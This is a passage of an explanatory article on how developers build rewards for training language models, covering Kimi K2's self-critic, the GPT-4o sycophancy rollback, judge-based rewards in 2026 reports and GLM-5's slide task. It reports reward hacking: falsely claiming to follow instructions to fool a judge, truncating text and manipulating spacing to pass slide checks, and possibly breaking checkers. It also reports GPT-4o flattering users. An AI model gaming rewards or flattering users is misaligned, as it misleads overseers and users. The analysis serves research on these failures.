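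Moonshot AI also used automatic checks where possible to train Kimi K2, released in 2025. It compared answers to mathematics and logic problems with known answers and ran tests on programs. Code checked whether responses followed instructions such as a length limit, while a language model judged instructions that needed interpretation. The model being trained could mislead that judge by falsely claiming to have followed an instruction, so Moonshot added a separate check for such claims.

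For creative writing and other subjective tasks, K2 judges its own answers.

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt. Acting as a critic, it then compares them in pairs, using rubrics. Some rubrics describe the assistant's general values, some target reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of instruction.
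3. K2 also keeps answering questions that a checker can mark. Moonshot uses these results to update the critic throughout training.

The third step needs no new human preferences. It also uses the current policy's answers, which keeps the critic up to date, as fresh labels did for Christiano and colleagues' reward model. But an answer key can only correct the critic's mistakes on questions that have a right answer. If the critic overrates flowery prose, marking mathematics answers won't reveal it. The method depends on better judgement in mathematics carrying over to writing, which is plausible for spotting contradictions and much less so for taste.

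### The GPT-4o rollback

A reward based directly on human feedback can go wrong too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

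The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this can happen even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ in the total, the two answers earn

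$$\text{honest} = 0.7 - 0.2w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The honest answer scores higher when $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary reward still accounts for up to two thirds of the total. Testing either reward alone would not show where this threshold lies.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the problem, and testers had instructions to focus on tone and style. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and OpenAI released it. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked an answer when they read it, so they couldn't serve as an independent gold standard. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when their training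 judge and gold judge shared a weakness.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to adjust its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and to add safeguards for honesty. We can't tell from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update changed several things at once. The failure was also unusually visible, and users complained within days. A bias that people enjoyed and didn't notice might never lead to a public explanation.

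### Reward mixes in 2026

By 2026, developers were using judges for much of what scalar reward models used to do. The table shows the rewards that four reports describe. *GLM-5* (2026) comes from Z.ai and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) from StepFun, both Chinese companies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers DeepSeek's latest series, and *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes models trained to carry out tasks with tools.

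| Report | Checker | Scalar reward model | Judge | Notable change or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Software and terminal tasks, slide layout, parts of general answers | General answers | General answers | Repaired the slide renderer after reward hacking |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, exact instructions, code | None | Science and mathematics, chat, search, research reports | Penalises judges for flawed reasoning |
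| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to verify | None | Tasks that are hard to verify | Replaced scalar models with the policy acting as judge |
| *AgentOmnia* | Answers that rules can match, required formats | None described | Tasks with rubrics | Sends an attempt to a judge if the checker fails to run |

Z.ai, StepFun and DeepSeek all publish their models' weights. Companies that keep their models private may use a different mix.

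All four still use checkers, but the developers disagree about scalar models. *GLM-5* describes scalar models as efficient and consistent, but easier to hack than judges because a policy can exploit superficial patterns. It describes judges as noisier. This noise is a disadvantage, unlike the reward variance in Razin and colleagues' theory. Z.ai combined both kinds of reward with rules, while DeepSeek dropped scalar models. Both policies were good enough to release, so their success doesn't show which decision was better.

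### A judge that shares the policy's weights

In DeepSeek-V4, the network that writes the answers also scores them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek reports that this gives very robust scores and needs only a small set of varied human annotations. If so, needing so few labels is a strong reason to use it. The design resembles Kimi K2's critic and shares a potential weakness. If the network can't detect that a claim is false, it may write the claim and then approve it. Malik and colleagues found that even scalar reward models give higher scores to text from the language model they started from, and in DeepSeek-V4 the same network does both the writing and the scoring.

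The quality of the finished model is poor evidence of how well this reward works. DeepSeek trained specialists in different subjects, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. The final model's benchmark scores therefore also depend on the pretraining data, the choice of specialists and how well the imitation worked.

### StepFun's short comparisons

*Step 3.5 Flash* includes two comparisons that are closer to controlled experiments. In the first, StepFun trained an internal model for 450 steps on science and mathematics problems, and verifying answers with a language model beat a standard rule-based checker by an average of 2.0%. Ackermann and colleagues had found the opposite with a small judge. A strong judge, though, can recognise a correct answer in a form that the rule doesn't accept.

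For chat, StepFun uses a reasoning judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The reward is the estimated probability that the answer beats the reference. A training step covers 512 prompts with 8 answers each, so it takes 4,096 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt would take 14,336.

Once the policy is much better than the fixed reference, further improvements raise its win rate less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, increasing an answer's score by 1 point raises its win rate from 50% to 73% if the answer started level with the reference, but only from 95% to 98% if it started 3 points ahead. A developer may therefore have to replace the reference as the policy improves.

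The judge reduces the reward for overlong answers and gives zero reward to answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. These rules limit how much reward a policy can gain from answers that only look good, but they work only if something detects the fabrication or overconfidence.

The second comparison is about the judge's own training. StepFun trains the judge on preference pairs with a loss similar to a scalar model's, so it still needs preference data. As Wang, Wang and colleagues also found, a judge can pick the right answer for bad reasons. StepFun uses another model to detect this and reduce the judge's reward. In a 200-step test, this addition improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. Both tests were short and used an internal model, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking later in a long run.

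Finer scores did not always help. For research reports, StepFun first had a judge mark each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often did not match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three marks into two reward levels. Training then moved faster towards the behaviour experts wanted.

### Slides that fit by cutting off the text

The clearest case of reward hacking in these reports involves a hand-written reward. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to write presentation slides as web pages and rewarded it for properties such as the size and position of each element. The policy learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without producing good slides. Z.ai changed the program that displays the slides so that these tricks no longer worked.

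Afterwards, 92% of pages had the correct 16:9 shape, up from 40%, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons. But the training also included filtering and further fine-tuning, and GLM-5 differs from GLM-4.5 in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from repairing the reward. Engineers could repair the reward because they could read and change its code.

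Z.ai also adds answers written by human experts to its general training. It had noticed that models trained only on model-written answers drift towards wordy, formulaic prose. A language-model judge might not penalize that style, since its own writing is often similar.

### Routing, broken checkers and judging cost

A system that mixes rewards must select which to apply to each attempt. *AgentOmnia* describes a router that chooses rules, a rubric or both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead, so a good answer doesn't lose its reward because of a software fault. But if the judge is easier to satisfy than the rule, the policy could earn more reward by writing answers that break the checker. Z.ai excludes coding attempts whose test environment crashes, so a crash at least earns no reward.

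AgentOmnia's developers convert every reward to 0 or 1. In group-relative training, this prevents tiny differences in score from causing large updates. For example, eight answers that each meet 70% to 75% of a rubric get the same reward unless the cut-off falls between them. However, training also ignores real improvements that don't cross the cut-off.

Running the judges is now one of the main limits on training speed, according to *AgentOmnia*. The developers also found average accuracy too crude for choosing a judge, because it can hide the errors that matter most during optimisation. Robometer's good overall score on the drawer task hid an error of this kind. The AgentOmnia developers instead test candidate judges on five measures designed for group-relative training.
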